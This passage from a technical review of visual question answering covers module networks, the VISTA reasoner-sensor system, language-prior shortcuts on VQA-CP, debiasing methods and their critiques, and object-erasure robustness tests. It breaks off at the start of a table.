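Andreas and colleagues tested NMN on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes/no questions about simple colored shapes. NMN scored 90.6%, while a model that combined CNN features with an LSTM scored 65.3%, barely more than always giving the most common answer (63.0%). When they removed the longest questions, which need six modules, from the training data, NMN still answered 89.7% of those questions correctly, so what the modules learned from short questions also worked on longer ones. But the shapes were easy to recognize,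 and there were only eight modules to learn.

Composing modules helps less with most questions about photographs because, as Andreas and colleagues observe, these usually require only one or two pieces of information from the image. "What sport is she playing?" might need one find step and one describe step. If the describe module answers "tennis" whenever the attention map covers a racket, it has learned a context shortcut. Composition does not prevent this because the shortcut is within a single module.

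### The question encoder beside the modules

NMN's modules do not answer photographic questions on their own. An LSTM reads the whole question and produces its own probabilities for the answers without using the image. The model then combines the two sets of probabilities. These are the scores on VQA v1, with the blind LSTM's taken from the original study of the dataset:

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
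|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules alone | 69.4% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 42.7% |
| Blind LSTM | 78.2% | 35.7% | 26.6% | 48.8% |
| Modules and LSTM | 77.7% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 54.8% |

The modules alone did worse than an LSTM that never received an image, even on the questions in the "other" column, where the image should matter most. Adding the modules to this blind LSTM raised its score by six points, but brought no improvement on yes/no questions.

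The combination is a weighted geometric average. If p_m(k) is the modules' probability for answer k and p_q(k) is the LSTM's, then

log p(k) = λ log p_m(k) + (1 − λ) log p_q(k) + constant

where the model sets λ from the question and the image. For any given λ, this is a sum of a term from the modules and a term from the question. Suppose the banana is green and the modules give "green" 0.7 and "yellow" 0.3, while the LSTM has learned that 90% of bananas are yellow. With λ = 0.5, the model answers "yellow" with a probability of 0.66. It answers "green" only if λ is above 0.72.

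Andreas and colleagues included the LSTM for two reasons. Their parser reduces both "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" to what(fly), although the answers should be "kite" and "kites". They also wanted the model to guess "brown" for the color of a bear when the image is poor. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, calls the averaging a workaround for the information lost in parsing. The LSTM also lets the language prior affect the answer directly. Training the LSTM and the modules together leaves the modules with less to learn on questions that the LSTM can already answer.

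### How the question reaches SNMN's answers

Hu and colleagues' equations for SNMN contain no separate question encoder of this kind. The question affects the answer scores through the module weights w⁽ᵗ⁾ and through the answer module, which has the same form as N2NMN's describe module but receives c_t instead of t.

The vector c_t, which is meant to contain only the words for the current step, is a weighted sum of the vectors h_s, each produced by an LSTM that has read the whole question. The vector at "color" can therefore also encode that the question is about a banana. N2NMN instead uses plain word vectors in its modules, so "color" has the same vector in every question, and "banana" can reach the describe module only if the attention weights include it.

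As in UpDown, multiplying the image and question vectors doesn't guarantee that the image affects the answer, so the module could still reproduce the language prior. The equations alone don't show whether SNMN learns this shortcut.

### Modules that do not do what their names say

In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a module uses more of the question than its name implies. A CLEVR question asked about something to the right of a red metallic object, and the find module attended to "right" as well as "metallic red thing". They suggest that the module could use this to search mainly in the left half of the image, since the next step would look to the right. This is a sensible way to answer the question, but a module that works like this no longer finds every red metallic object.

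Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how common such behavior is. They call a model module-wise faithful if each module's output is what a person reading the program would expect. They tested this on NLVR2, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

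equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

In one example, a basic module network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed one of the dogs because it had done some of the filtering itself.

Their network uses LXMERT to encode the sentence and the detected objects, and its find and filter modules give each object box a probability. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. Subramanian and colleagues counted a box as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with an annotated box. They then combined precision (the share of selected boxes that were correct) and recall (the share of annotated boxes that the module found) into an F1 score. The detector's boxes limited the best possible score to 0.89. All versions of the model received correct programs, so parsing errors cannot explain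 the results:

| Version of the module network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Count module with access to image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module that also handles overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, without sentence context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained find and filter modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
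| The same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version was by far the least faithful. Its count module received the image features, so it could do the work of the find and filter modules itself. In one example, the find module gave most boxes meaningless probabilities, but the count module still returned the correct number, three. A count module that receives only the probabilities and adds them up can't do this. But a correct count is still weak evidence of which boxes the model selected. In a picture of two dogs and two cats, a find[dogs] module that selected the cats would still lead to the right count.

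Sentence context causes the same kind of problem that SNMN's word vectors could. In a phrase such as "red car", LXMERT's vector for "car" may already include "red", so the find module selects only red cars and the filter module has nothing left to remove. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the other words before encoding, faithfulness rose, but accuracy fell by about two points. Pretraining the find and filter modules on questions with labeled boxes raised faithfulness without reducing accuracy. Even the best version did poorly on rare objects, with an F1 score of 0.05 for safety pins, compared with 0.71 for dogs.

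Faithful modules did not reliably make the model more robust. On three tests with longer programs or new combinations of modules, the more faithful versions did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. Subramanian and colleagues also tested a module network for questions about written passages, using questions about minimums and "less than" after it had learned about maximums and "greater than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised its F1 score for answers from 32.3 to 78.3. Supervision can help, but a low faithfulness score doesn't prove that a model uses shortcuts, because the right reasoning may be happening in the wrong module.

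Steps that look clear can also mislead people about a model. Hu and colleagues showed people the maps and words that SNMN and MAC used at each step. People rated their clarity on a four-point scale, giving SNMN 3.47 with expert layouts and 3.33 without, and MAC 2.46. They then judged from the steps whether the model's answer was right, on a set where half the answers were wrong. Their judgments were correct 54.5% of the time for SNMN with expert layouts, 62.5% without, and 56.5% for MAC, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Only the 62.5% is clearly better than guessing. People judged least accurately from the steps they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to imitate the expert's layouts without solving the problem that way.

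### Programs written by language models

By 2023, a language model could write the program. VisProg (Gupta and Kembhavi) and ViperGPT (Surís, Menon and Vondrick) give a language model a list of vision tools and prompt it to write code that answers the question. For the cup question, the code might use a detector to find the cup, crop the image to the area on its left and use another model to identify the color of what is there. The tools are existing models, so neither system has to train the modules together, and neither needs expert layouts.

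Using tools trained elsewhere prevents a find module from learning to do a different module's job. But the tools have their own shortcuts. For example, if the last step passes a crop to a VQA model, that model can still take a context shortcut within the crop. The language model also writes its program before any tool has processed the image, so it can't change its plan if the first step finds two cups. And it can use only the tools on its list. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this limitation in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* by using ordinary language instead of code.

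### VISTA

#### A reasoner that cannot see and a sensor that cannot reason

Ye and colleagues' system, VISTA (Visual-Information Separation for Text-based Analysis), divides the work between two models. The reasoner, the language model Qwen2.5-7B, receives the question and the answer options but not the image. It generates up to 24 short questions about the image, one at a time. The sensor, a vision-language model that they do not train further, receives only the image and the current question. It does not receive the original question, the answer options or the reasoner's earlier questions.

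The sensor's instructions allow it to report an object's presence, basic properties and location, simple visible activities, the text on signs, and object counts, and to give a short overview of the scene. It should answer anything else with "I cannot answer this question." In one example, the original question was whether some men in a picture were assembling parts of a building. A vision-language model on its own answered "yes", apparently because of scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA's reasoner queried the sensor about what the men were doing and answered "no".

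Ye and colleagues trained the reasoner with reinforcement learning. It attempted each training question eight times, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Training made the steps in attempts with above-average rewards more likely. They used only 641 questions, after removing those that language models could answer reliably without the image.

#### Results on misleading scenes

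The main test is SpuriVerse, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs with misleading cues. MMVP tests basic visual details, and SeedBench covers everyday scenes. These are the results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both on its own and as VISTA's sensor:

| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, direct answer | 37.5% | 51.3% | 75.3% |
| Alone, step-by-step reasoning | 47.4% | 52.7% | 77.6% |
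| Alone, fine-tuned on the correct answers | 34.8% | 50.7% | 75.7% |
| Alone, reinforcement learning | 44.5% | 53.3% | 78.0% |
| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.3% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.8% | 50.0% | 76.4% |

Ye and colleagues highlight a gain of 16.3 points on SpuriVerse, but that compares VISTA, whose reasoner writes out its thoughts at every step, with a model that answers directly. When the same vision-language model reasons step by step, VISTA's lead is 6.4 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the separation and the training achieve together. Before training, VISTA did slightly worse than that step-by-step baseline. With Llama 3.2 Vision as the sensor, VISTA scored 46.5%, also 6.4 points above the best result for that model alone.

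Reinforcement learning raised VISTA's score on SpuriVerse by 7.5 points and lowered the vision-language model's by 2.9. Ye and colleagues conclude that training is more useful when perception and reasoning are separate. This is plausible, but they trained VISTA's reasoner with a learning rate ten times higher than the vision-language model's and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. Some of the difference may come from these settings.

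The sensor's refusals account for a modest part of the result. When the sensor was allowed to answer every question, VISTA's accuracy on SpuriVerse fell from 53.8% to 51.4%, still above the other systems, while its accuracy on SeedBench rose from 76.4% to 77.3%. These changes are consistent with the refusals keeping out both misleading and useful context. With Gemma 3, a sensor it had not trained with, the trained reasoner scored 43.9% on SpuriVerse, compared with 38.9% for Gemma 3 reasoning step by step on its own, but it was five points behind on SeedBench.

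#### What the theory adds

Ye and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a narrow channel between the two models limits overfitting. If the reasoner may ask T questions, and each reply is one of N possible messages (including a refusal), they show that the average gap between the training loss and the loss on new data is at most

√(2T log N)

The loss in their proof always lies between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1. With a single question and only two possible replies, the formula gives √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18. Longer conversations and more possible replies make it larger, so the bound is always above the largest possible gap. The bound also applies only to new data of the same kind as the training data, where a shortcut works as well as it did in training. The evidence for VISTA therefore comes from the experiments.

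#### Shortcuts that remain, and costs

The reasoner can have its own shortcuts, because it receives the question and the options. In the original version of SpuriVerse, more than 60% of the correct answers were option B, so Ye and colleagues shuffled the options for their main results. With Llama 3.2 Vision as the sensor, the trained system scored 55.1% before shuffling and 46.5% after. The sensor does not receive the options, so the reasoner had probably benefited from a preference for B.

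The sensor can still take context shortcuts. Reviewers who examined 100 of VISTA's mistakes across the three benchmarks attributed 56% to the sensor and 28% to the reasoner. The reasoner can sometimes correct the sensor's errors. For a picture of two sculptures, the sensor repeatedly answered that there were two people. The reasoner queried what was in the image, received the answer that it was two sculptures, and concluded on its tenth step that there were no people.

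Exchanges like this one use a lot of compute. After training, VISTA averaged 7.3 rounds per question on SpuriVerse, up from 3.4. Evaluating it on 1,200 questions, with 11 attempts at each, took 10 hours on an H200 GPU, compared with 2 hours for a single vision-language model, and reinforcement learning took 24 GPU-hours instead of 6. Ye and colleagues tested VISTA only on everyday photographs, because questions about charts or scientific diagrams are hard to break down into short factual questions that the sensor could answer.

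## Accuracy when the distribution of answers changes

All three families of model can learn the language prior, which helps them on an ordinary test set but not on VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors). Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP by re-dividing VQA so that the common answers differ between training and test. Every model they tried lost more than 20 points. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, but much of the reported improvement comes from exploiting the way VQA-CP divides the data.

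### How VQA-CP divides the questions

Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation questions of VQA and grouped them by question type and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but a question about a black dog belongs to another. They assigned each whole group to either training or test. The procedure repeatedly puts one group in the test set, then adds to the training set the group that covers the most test-set words still missing from training. It stops when the test set has about a third of the data. In v1, 98% of the words in the test questions, excluding words like "is" and "the", also occur in training questions.

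Suppose 900 questions begin "What sport is", and the answers are "tennis" (400), "skiing" (300) and "baseball" (200). A random split keeps these proportions, so a blind model that always answers "tennis" scores about 44% on both the training and test sets. VQA-CP might instead put the tennis and baseball questions in the training set and the skiing questions in the test set. The same model would score 67% on the training set and 0% on the test set.

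This is a harsh test even for a model that uses the image. In the example, "skiing" is never the correct answer to a "What sport is" question during training. The model has to learn the answer from other questions, such as "What is the man doing?", and apply it here, even though a rule that "skiing" is never the answer to "What sport is" fits the training data perfectly.

On yes/no questions, the image may not help reduce the training loss. If the answer to every "Is there a" question in training is "no", the conditional mutual information between answer and image is zero for these questions. (Annotators sometimes disagree, so a few other answers remain.) In VQA-CP v1, the usual training answer to "Is there a" is "no" and the correct test answer is "yes". Accuracy on these questions dropped by about 70% for all the models. A low score on VQA-CP is good evidence that a model follows the answer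 frequencies of its training data, but the training data alone may provide little signal for learning anything else.

### Results by architecture

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model twice, once on the ordinary division and once on the regrouped one:

| Model | Family | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | Blind | 35.1% | 8.4% | 32.1% | 8.8% |
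| LSTM | Blind | 48.2% | 20.2% | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| 2015 model | CNN+LSTM | 54.4% | 23.5% | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| NMN | Module network | 54.8% | 29.6% | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| SAN | Attention | 55.9% | 26.9% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| MCB | Attention | 61.0% | 34.4% | 59.7% | 36.3% |

Only SAN and NMN switch places in the ranking. SAN is slightly ahead of NMN on the ordinary splits but two to three points behind it on the regrouped ones. Among the models that use the image, MCB stays first and the CNN+LSTM model stays last, so the attention models MCB and SAN fall on either side of NMN on the regrouped splits.

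NMN's move ahead of SAN is weak evidence that modules help. Agrawal and colleagues regrouped VQA v2 three more times with different random seeds, and SAN's score ranged from 22.7% to 26.1% across the four regroupings. They did not report NMN's scores on the extra three, so its lead might not hold there. NMN's score also fell by about 25 points. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that its separate LSTM, which reads the question beside the modules, had learned the prior.

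The prior's effect is clearest on yes/no questions. The blind LSTM and all four models given images scored between 34% and 41%, worse than tossing a coin. On VQA-CP v1, the CNN+LSTM model did slightly worse than the blind LSTM (34.5% against 35.7%).

VQA-CP changes the distribution of answers between training and test but not the kind of image, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. Most of the photographs appear in both sets. VQA-CP v1 has about 370,000 questions, three per photograph, and so about 123,000 photographs. Training uses about 118,000 of them and the test about 87,000, so at least 82,000 appear in both, with different questions. VQA-CP therefore tests the use of image content only indirectly. A model that answers "skiing" whenever it detects skis could do well on the "what sport" questions, although this is as much a context shortcut as the racket rule.

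### GVQA

In the same paper, Agrawal and colleagues proposed GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering), an architecture that separates recognizing concepts from listing plausible answers. The question "What color is the dog?" specifies both what to recognize (the dog and its properties) and what kind of answer to give (a color). A network that learns the two together can easily associate "what color" with "white".

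For the question "What color is the dog?", a rule first removes the question type, "What color is the". Attention layers like SAN's use the remaining words to find the dog, and about 2,000 small classifiers estimate which concepts are present there, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". These layers and classifiers cannot associate "What color is the" with "white" because they never receive those words. A second network reads the whole question and picks one of 50 answer clusters, in this case colors. The final component combines the two outputs and answers "black". For a yes/no question such as "Is the cone green?", a grammar-based rule extracts "green" and another component checks whether the classifiers found it in the image.

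GVQA scored 39.2% on VQA-CP v1 and 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, while SAN scored 26.9% and 25.0%. Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where accuracy on v1 rose from 35.3% to 64.7%. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, GVQA scored 24.9% and SAN 24.7%. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the grammar-based rule with an LSTM, overall accuracy fell to 27.3%, close to SAN's. The rule, which passes on only a word such as "green", seems to have contributed more than recognizing concepts separately.

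GVQA is less accurate wherever the prior would have helped. On the ordinary splits, it scored 4.7 points below SAN on v1 and 3.8 points below it on v2. It can also choose the wrong cluster. For a question about the most prominent ingredient of a dish, it detected both carrots and pasta, but predicted that the answer would be a vegetable and so answered "carrots" instead of "pasta". The cluster network's first choice was right for only 54% of the v1 test questions. GVQA's intermediate outputs make such mistakes easy to trace, though.

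Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018) object in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* that GVQA, introduced in a paper with Agrawal as first author, is complicated and needs several stages of training. They changed the training objective instead, an approach that works with any architecture and that most later remedies also take.

### Training beside a biased model

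Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a small model that can learn only the bias. For VQA-CP, it receives the question type and nothing else. They then train the main model together with it. If b(k) is the biased model's probability for answer k and p(k) the main model's, the simplest combination is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The loss depends on p̂, but training adjusts only the main model, and at test time the main model answers alone.

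In a set of 100 bananas, 90 are yellow and 10 are green. The biased model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, and the main model starts at 0.5. If the main model were trained alone, each yellow banana would push it toward "yellow" by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each green one would push it toward "green" by the same amount. The pushes would total 45 toward "yellow" and 5 toward "green", so the model would quickly learn the prior. When the two models are combined, p̂ is already 0.9 for "yellow", so each yellow banana pushes by only 0.1 and each green one by 0.9. Both totals are then 9, so favoring "yellow" in general doesn't lower the loss, but the main model can still lower it by using the image to tell yellow bananas from green ones.

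On VQA-CP v2, this raised the accuracy of UpDown only from 39.2% to 39.9%. Clark and colleagues explain that the main model may learn where the biased model is unreliable and cancel it out there, which leads to errors when the main model answers alone. In their second version, the learned-mixin, the main model determines how much the bias counts for each example x:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b),  g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

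Here h is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a learned vector. The function g is always positive, so the model cannot reverse the bias. g was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the usual answer "no" was correct, and zero for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" makes no sense.

The main model can also set g near zero everywhere and learn the prior itself. To discourage this, a third version adds a penalty to the loss:

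R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b))

where H is the entropy. With g = 0, the two banana colors get equal weight and the entropy is 0.69, its maximum. With g = 1, it is 0.33. The penalty therefore favors a larger g. The learned-mixin scored 48.7% and the version with the penalty, usually called LMH, scored 52.1%. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strength of the penalty on the test set.

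*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar idea but multiplies the main model's scores by a mask computed from the question. RUBi raised SAN's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 25.0% to 37.6%, and UpDown's from 39.7% to 44.2%. SAN improved on all three kinds of question (yes/no, number and other). UpDown's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 67.1% on yes/no questions but fell from 46.1% to 39.6% on "other" questions.

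### Training on altered samples

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) changes the training data. For "What color is the man's tie?", its method (CSS) hides the tie by masking the detector's features, without editing the photograph, and trains the model to treat "not green" as the correct answer.

The method has to find the tie without labels for the relevant objects. It starts with the detected objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer. It then measures how much each object's features v_i contribute to the probability of the correct answer a, by adding up the entries of the gradient:

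s(a, v_i) = (∇_{v_i} P(a))ᵀ 1

A softmax turns these contributions into shares, and CSS masks the smallest set of objects with a combined share above 65%. To label the altered image, it gives the model only the objects it masked. If the model's top answers for those objects include the original correct answer, CSS removes that answer from the label. In many cases the label is then zero for every answer. CSS also alters questions in a similar way, by hiding important words such as "tie".

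CSS raised the plain UpDown model's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by only 1.5 points, from 39.7% to 41.2%. Added to Clark and colleagues' simplest combination, it raised accuracy from 39.9% to 48.3%, and with LMH it reached 58.95%, a record at the time. With the simplest combination, yes/no accuracy rose from 42.0% to 70.4%, while accuracy on questions with other kinds of answer stayed at about 46%. If CSS had taught the model to find the object a question asks about, accuracy on questions about colors and objects should have improved as well.

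### High scores from guessing the opposite

Regrouping the data makes common training answers rare in the test set and rare ones common. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) tested how well a method can score by exploiting this. One of their methods ignores the image and everything in the question except its type. It counts how often each answer appears in training for that type, then guesses at random, choosing each answer with probability inversely proportional to its count. If 90% of the training answers are "no" and 10% are "yes", it guesses "yes" 90% of the time.

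Another method takes a trained UpDown model and rules out whatever answer it ranks first. A third, closer to published remedies, also shows UpDown each question with a random image and lowers the score of the correct answer there. These are their results on VQA-CP v2, with the published LMH scores for comparison:

| Method | Held-out training questions | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
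| UpDown | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Inverted random guesses | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| UpDown, top answer ruled out | 30.9% | 40.6% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| UpDown, random images | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |
| LMH | not reported | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% |

The random guesses beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions, and their overall score is slightly above GVQA's 31.3%. As the first column shows, the guesses are still no use to someone who wants an answer about a photograph.

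Teney and colleagues criticize three common practices. Many methods use the question type or otherwise rely on how VQA-CP divides the data, as Clark and colleagues' biased model does. Researchers often choose settings on the test set because VQA-CP has no validation set, and this can unintentionally favor inversion. Finally, researchers usually check ordinary accuracy by retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and there is less to invert. The random-image method lost only 2.7 points in that check, but more than 10 points on held-out questions from VQA-CP's own training set.

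They recommend testing one trained model on both kinds of data and looking mainly at questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, because these are hard to guess. When they trained on these questions alone, with a milder setting, the random-image method gained 2.0 points on the test and lost 2.3 on held-out questions. Unshuffling, an earlier method by Teney, gained 4.7 and lost 0.8. Some remedies therefore seem to help, but much less than the overall scores suggest.

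### Better scores with the wrong regions

Remedies that train a model to depend on human-marked regions work about as well with random ones, as Shrestha and colleagues found. They tested two, HINT and SCR, which both penalize UpDown if its answer is more sensitive to unimportant regions than to important ones. (All three authors also worked on the critique by Teney and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.)

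UpDown scored 40.1% on VQA-CP v2. HINT raised this to 48.2% with human markings of the important image regions, 48.0% with the markings reversed so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and 48.1% with random regions. SCR scored 49.1%, 49.2% and 49.1% under the same three conditions. Different versions of the same method also got mostly the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of about 90% or more.

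All the versions lowered accuracy on the training set, from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that this alone made the models forget the prior. To test this, they added a second term to the loss that trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero:

L = BCE(P, A) + BCE(P, 0)

where BCE is the binary cross-entropy, P the model's scores and A the correct ones. Applying the second term to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9%, without any markings. CSS often trains on all-zero labels too, so part of its effect might have the same explanation, though neither critique tested it.

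Shrestha and colleagues argue that a model that really used the right regions would improve in training as well as in the test. This standard seems too strict, since giving up a prior that is usually right can lower training accuracy even if the model uses the image better. The results with random regions are much stronger evidence. Models trained with the human markings did rely on relevant regions more often than the other versions. Even so, for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the region with the most influence was not among the three most relevant.

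### Pretrained models and rare answers in GQA

Models with large-scale pretraining still lose accuracy when the distribution of answers changes. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) found that the accuracy of every transformer model it tested dropped by at least 22% from VQA v2 to VQA-CP. The accuracy of CF-VQA, an older kind of model with a remedy for language priors, dropped by 10%. The paper concludes that building in knowledge of the bias helps more than scale. But CF-VQA's remedy targets the shift in VQA-CP, so its advantage may not carry over to other shifts. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023), Peng, Wei and colleagues report that LXMERT gained ten points under changed answer distributions when they trained it on variants of the questions, without any special remedy.

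VQA-CP makes sense only for models that learn their answer frequencies from its training set. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (Kervadec et al., 2020) avoids this restriction with GQA-OOD, a benchmark that selects questions from GQA and scores rare and frequent answers separately. It groups questions by context, because an answer such as "blue" can be rare for roses and common for violets. Within the groups where a few answers dominate, acc-tail is the accuracy on questions with rare answers, acc-head is the accuracy on the rest, and acc-all is the accuracy on both together.

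If 80 of 100 roses are red, a model that always answers "red" has an acc-all of 80%, an acc-head of 100% and an acc-tail of 0%. A model that inverts the usual answer frequencies would score higher on acc-tail but lower on acc-head, so comparing the two would expose the trick that works on VQA-CP. *Visual Question Answering*, a 2023 survey, reports that models tended to fail on rare answers and that none of the bias-reduction methods Kervadec and colleagues tried improved acc-tail.

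## Removing objects from the image

VQA-CP changes which answers are common but not the photographs. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues kept the questions, erased objects from the photographs and checked whether three trained models responded correctly. Some edits are invariant, meaning the correct answer stays the same. Erasing a person standing next to a surfboard, for example, does not change the surfboard's color. Other edits are covariant, meaning the answer should change in a known way. Erasing one of three giraffes should reduce the count to two. A flip is a prediction that changes under an invariant edit or fails to change as required under a covariant one.

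### Choosing and erasing the objects

The photographs come from VQA v2, so all of them have COCO's outlines of objects in 80 categories. To determine which objects a question is about, Agarwal and colleagues made a long list that links everyday words to these categories. For example, "man", "child", "biker" and "he" all belong to "person". If a category appeared in the image but not in the question or the answer, they treated it as irrelevant and therefore safe to erase.

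They erased objects with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network fills the hole with plausible background while another learns to tell the results from real photographs. Large holes left the image badly distorted, so they erased a category only if its largest instance covered less than 10% of the image. They also avoided objects too close to whatever the question is about. If M is the set of pixels inside an object's slightly widened outline, the overlap is

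overlap = |M_erased ∩ M_asked about| / |M_asked about|

and it had to be below 10%. If the person's outline covers 5% of the surfboard's, the edit goes ahead, but at 20% it does not.

They used only questions to which all ten annotators had given the same answer, about a third of VQA v2, so a changed prediction can't be a switch between two acceptable answers. These questions are probably easier than average, so predictions may change more often on ordinary ones.

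The resulting set of invariant edits, IV-VQA, has 256,604 edited examples for training and 108,239 for testing. Each edit removes every instance of one object category. Test questions that allow at least one edit have an average of 2.4 edited versions.

The covariant set, CV-VQA, covers only counting questions, and each edit removes one of the objects to be counted. Agarwal and colleagues kept a question only if the number of COCO outlines matched the annotators' count. They erased an instance only if it covered less than 10% of the image and its widened outline did not touch any other instance's outline. This left 3,743 edited examples for testing.

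The human check of IV-VQA covered 4,960 edits, sampled across 65 question types from the 27,621 test edits on which at least one model had flipped. Three annotators judged whether the original answer was still correct for the edited image, and all three accepted it in 91% of cases. Even if bad edits caused all the flips in the other 9%, a flip rate of 17.9% would fall only to about 16.3%. This figure is rough because the sample gave rare question types more weight than they have in the full set. The annotators judged only the answer, so an image in which the surfboard is still white passes the check even if there is an odd smudge beside it.

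### Flips under invariant edits

Agarwal and colleagues trained a CNN+LSTM model, the attention model SAAA and the module network SNMN on the ordinary VQA v2 training set. These are the results on IV-VQA, with accuracy measured on the original images:

| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| All flips | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
| Right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
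| Wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 3.53% | 1.58% | 1.12% |

In one right-to-wrong flip, the GAN erased the ball from an image of a soccer field, and all three models changed their answer to "tennis". In a wrong-to-right flip, it removed a pink umbrella, and the models then gave the correct color for a balloon. In a wrong-to-wrong flip, a model might call a blue kite "red" and then, after a car is removed from the background, call it "green".

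Measuring only accuracy would hide nearly all of this, because flips from correct to incorrect almost cancel out flips from incorrect to correct. The share of correct answers is only 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on the edited images than on the originals.

The soccer example also shows a weakness in how Agarwal and colleagues chose objects. A ball is good evidence about which sport people are playing, but their procedure counts it as irrelevant because neither "What sport is this?" nor "soccer" mentions a ball. The field and players still show that the sport is soccer after the ball is removed, so a good model should still answer correctly. But a model that had used the ball was not necessarily taking a shortcut. In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to models that explain their answers. They erase objects that appear in the explanation but not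 in the question or answer, and these objects are even more likely to be relevant.

A low flip rate isn't enough to show that a model is robust either. A blind model never flips on IV-VQA, because the question stays the same. The flip rate therefore has to be read together with accuracy, or with a test such as CV-VQA, where a blind model flips every time.

### Wrong answers that become right

Agarwal and colleagues consider the wrong-to-right flips especially revealing. Suppose that a model did not use the erased object and that the edit only disturbed its prediction at random. The CNN+LSTM model was wrong on 39.8% of the questions and chose from a list of 3,000 answers, so they put the chance of a wrong-to-right flip at

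39.8% × 1/3,000 ≈ 0.013%

The actual rate was 6.9%, about 500 times as high. They conclude that in these cases the model had based its wrong answer on the object they erased.

This calculation assumes that a disturbed model is equally likely to pick any of the 3,000 answers, which is implausible. For "Is there a cat?", only "yes" and "no" are serious candidates. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49, a slight change anywhere in the image can reverse their order, and if "yes" was wrong, the new answer is right. Of the flips that began with a wrong answer, 64% to 69% ended with the right one, which suggests that the right answer was often already the model's second choice.

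Random disturbance would also explain why answers change from right to wrong almost as often as from wrong to right, since the original and edited images would then be just two noisy versions of the same input. But the rates would also be nearly equal if the removed objects misled the model almost as often as they helped it. The flip rates can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to disturb the image without removing anything.

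### Whether editing traces cause flips

Erasing an object usually leaves traces, such as a blurred patch or a slight break in the texture. The training photographs contain no such traces, so a model might change its answer because of them rather than the missing object. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, point out that the image regions in both edited sets are distributed very differently from those in the training data.

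When Agarwal and colleagues kept only edits with no overlap between the erased object and the object in the question, the flip rates hardly changed (17.2%, 7.5% and 6.4%), so damage to the object in the question is not the main cause of the flips. For the CNN+LSTM model, they also found that the rate of right-to-wrong flips was about 7% when the erased object covered less than 1% of the image and 8.7% when it covered 9–10%.

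The size of the removed object has only a weak effect on how often the answer flips. If either traces or the model's dependence on the object were responsible, we would expect larger objects to cause many more flips, because they leave larger holes and contribute more to the image vector. The weak effect fits better with a third possibility, that many flips occur on questions where the model was close to undecided and almost any change to the image would flip its answer.

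Agarwal and colleagues report no control in which an image goes through the editor and comes out with nothing removed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does include one. The task is visual entailment, in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from an image, contradicts it or does neither. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, processed the images for 500 such items twice. Once it had to remove an object, and once it had to preserve everything. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which either answered at once or reasoned step by step first:

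| | Flips, nothing removed | Flips, object removed |
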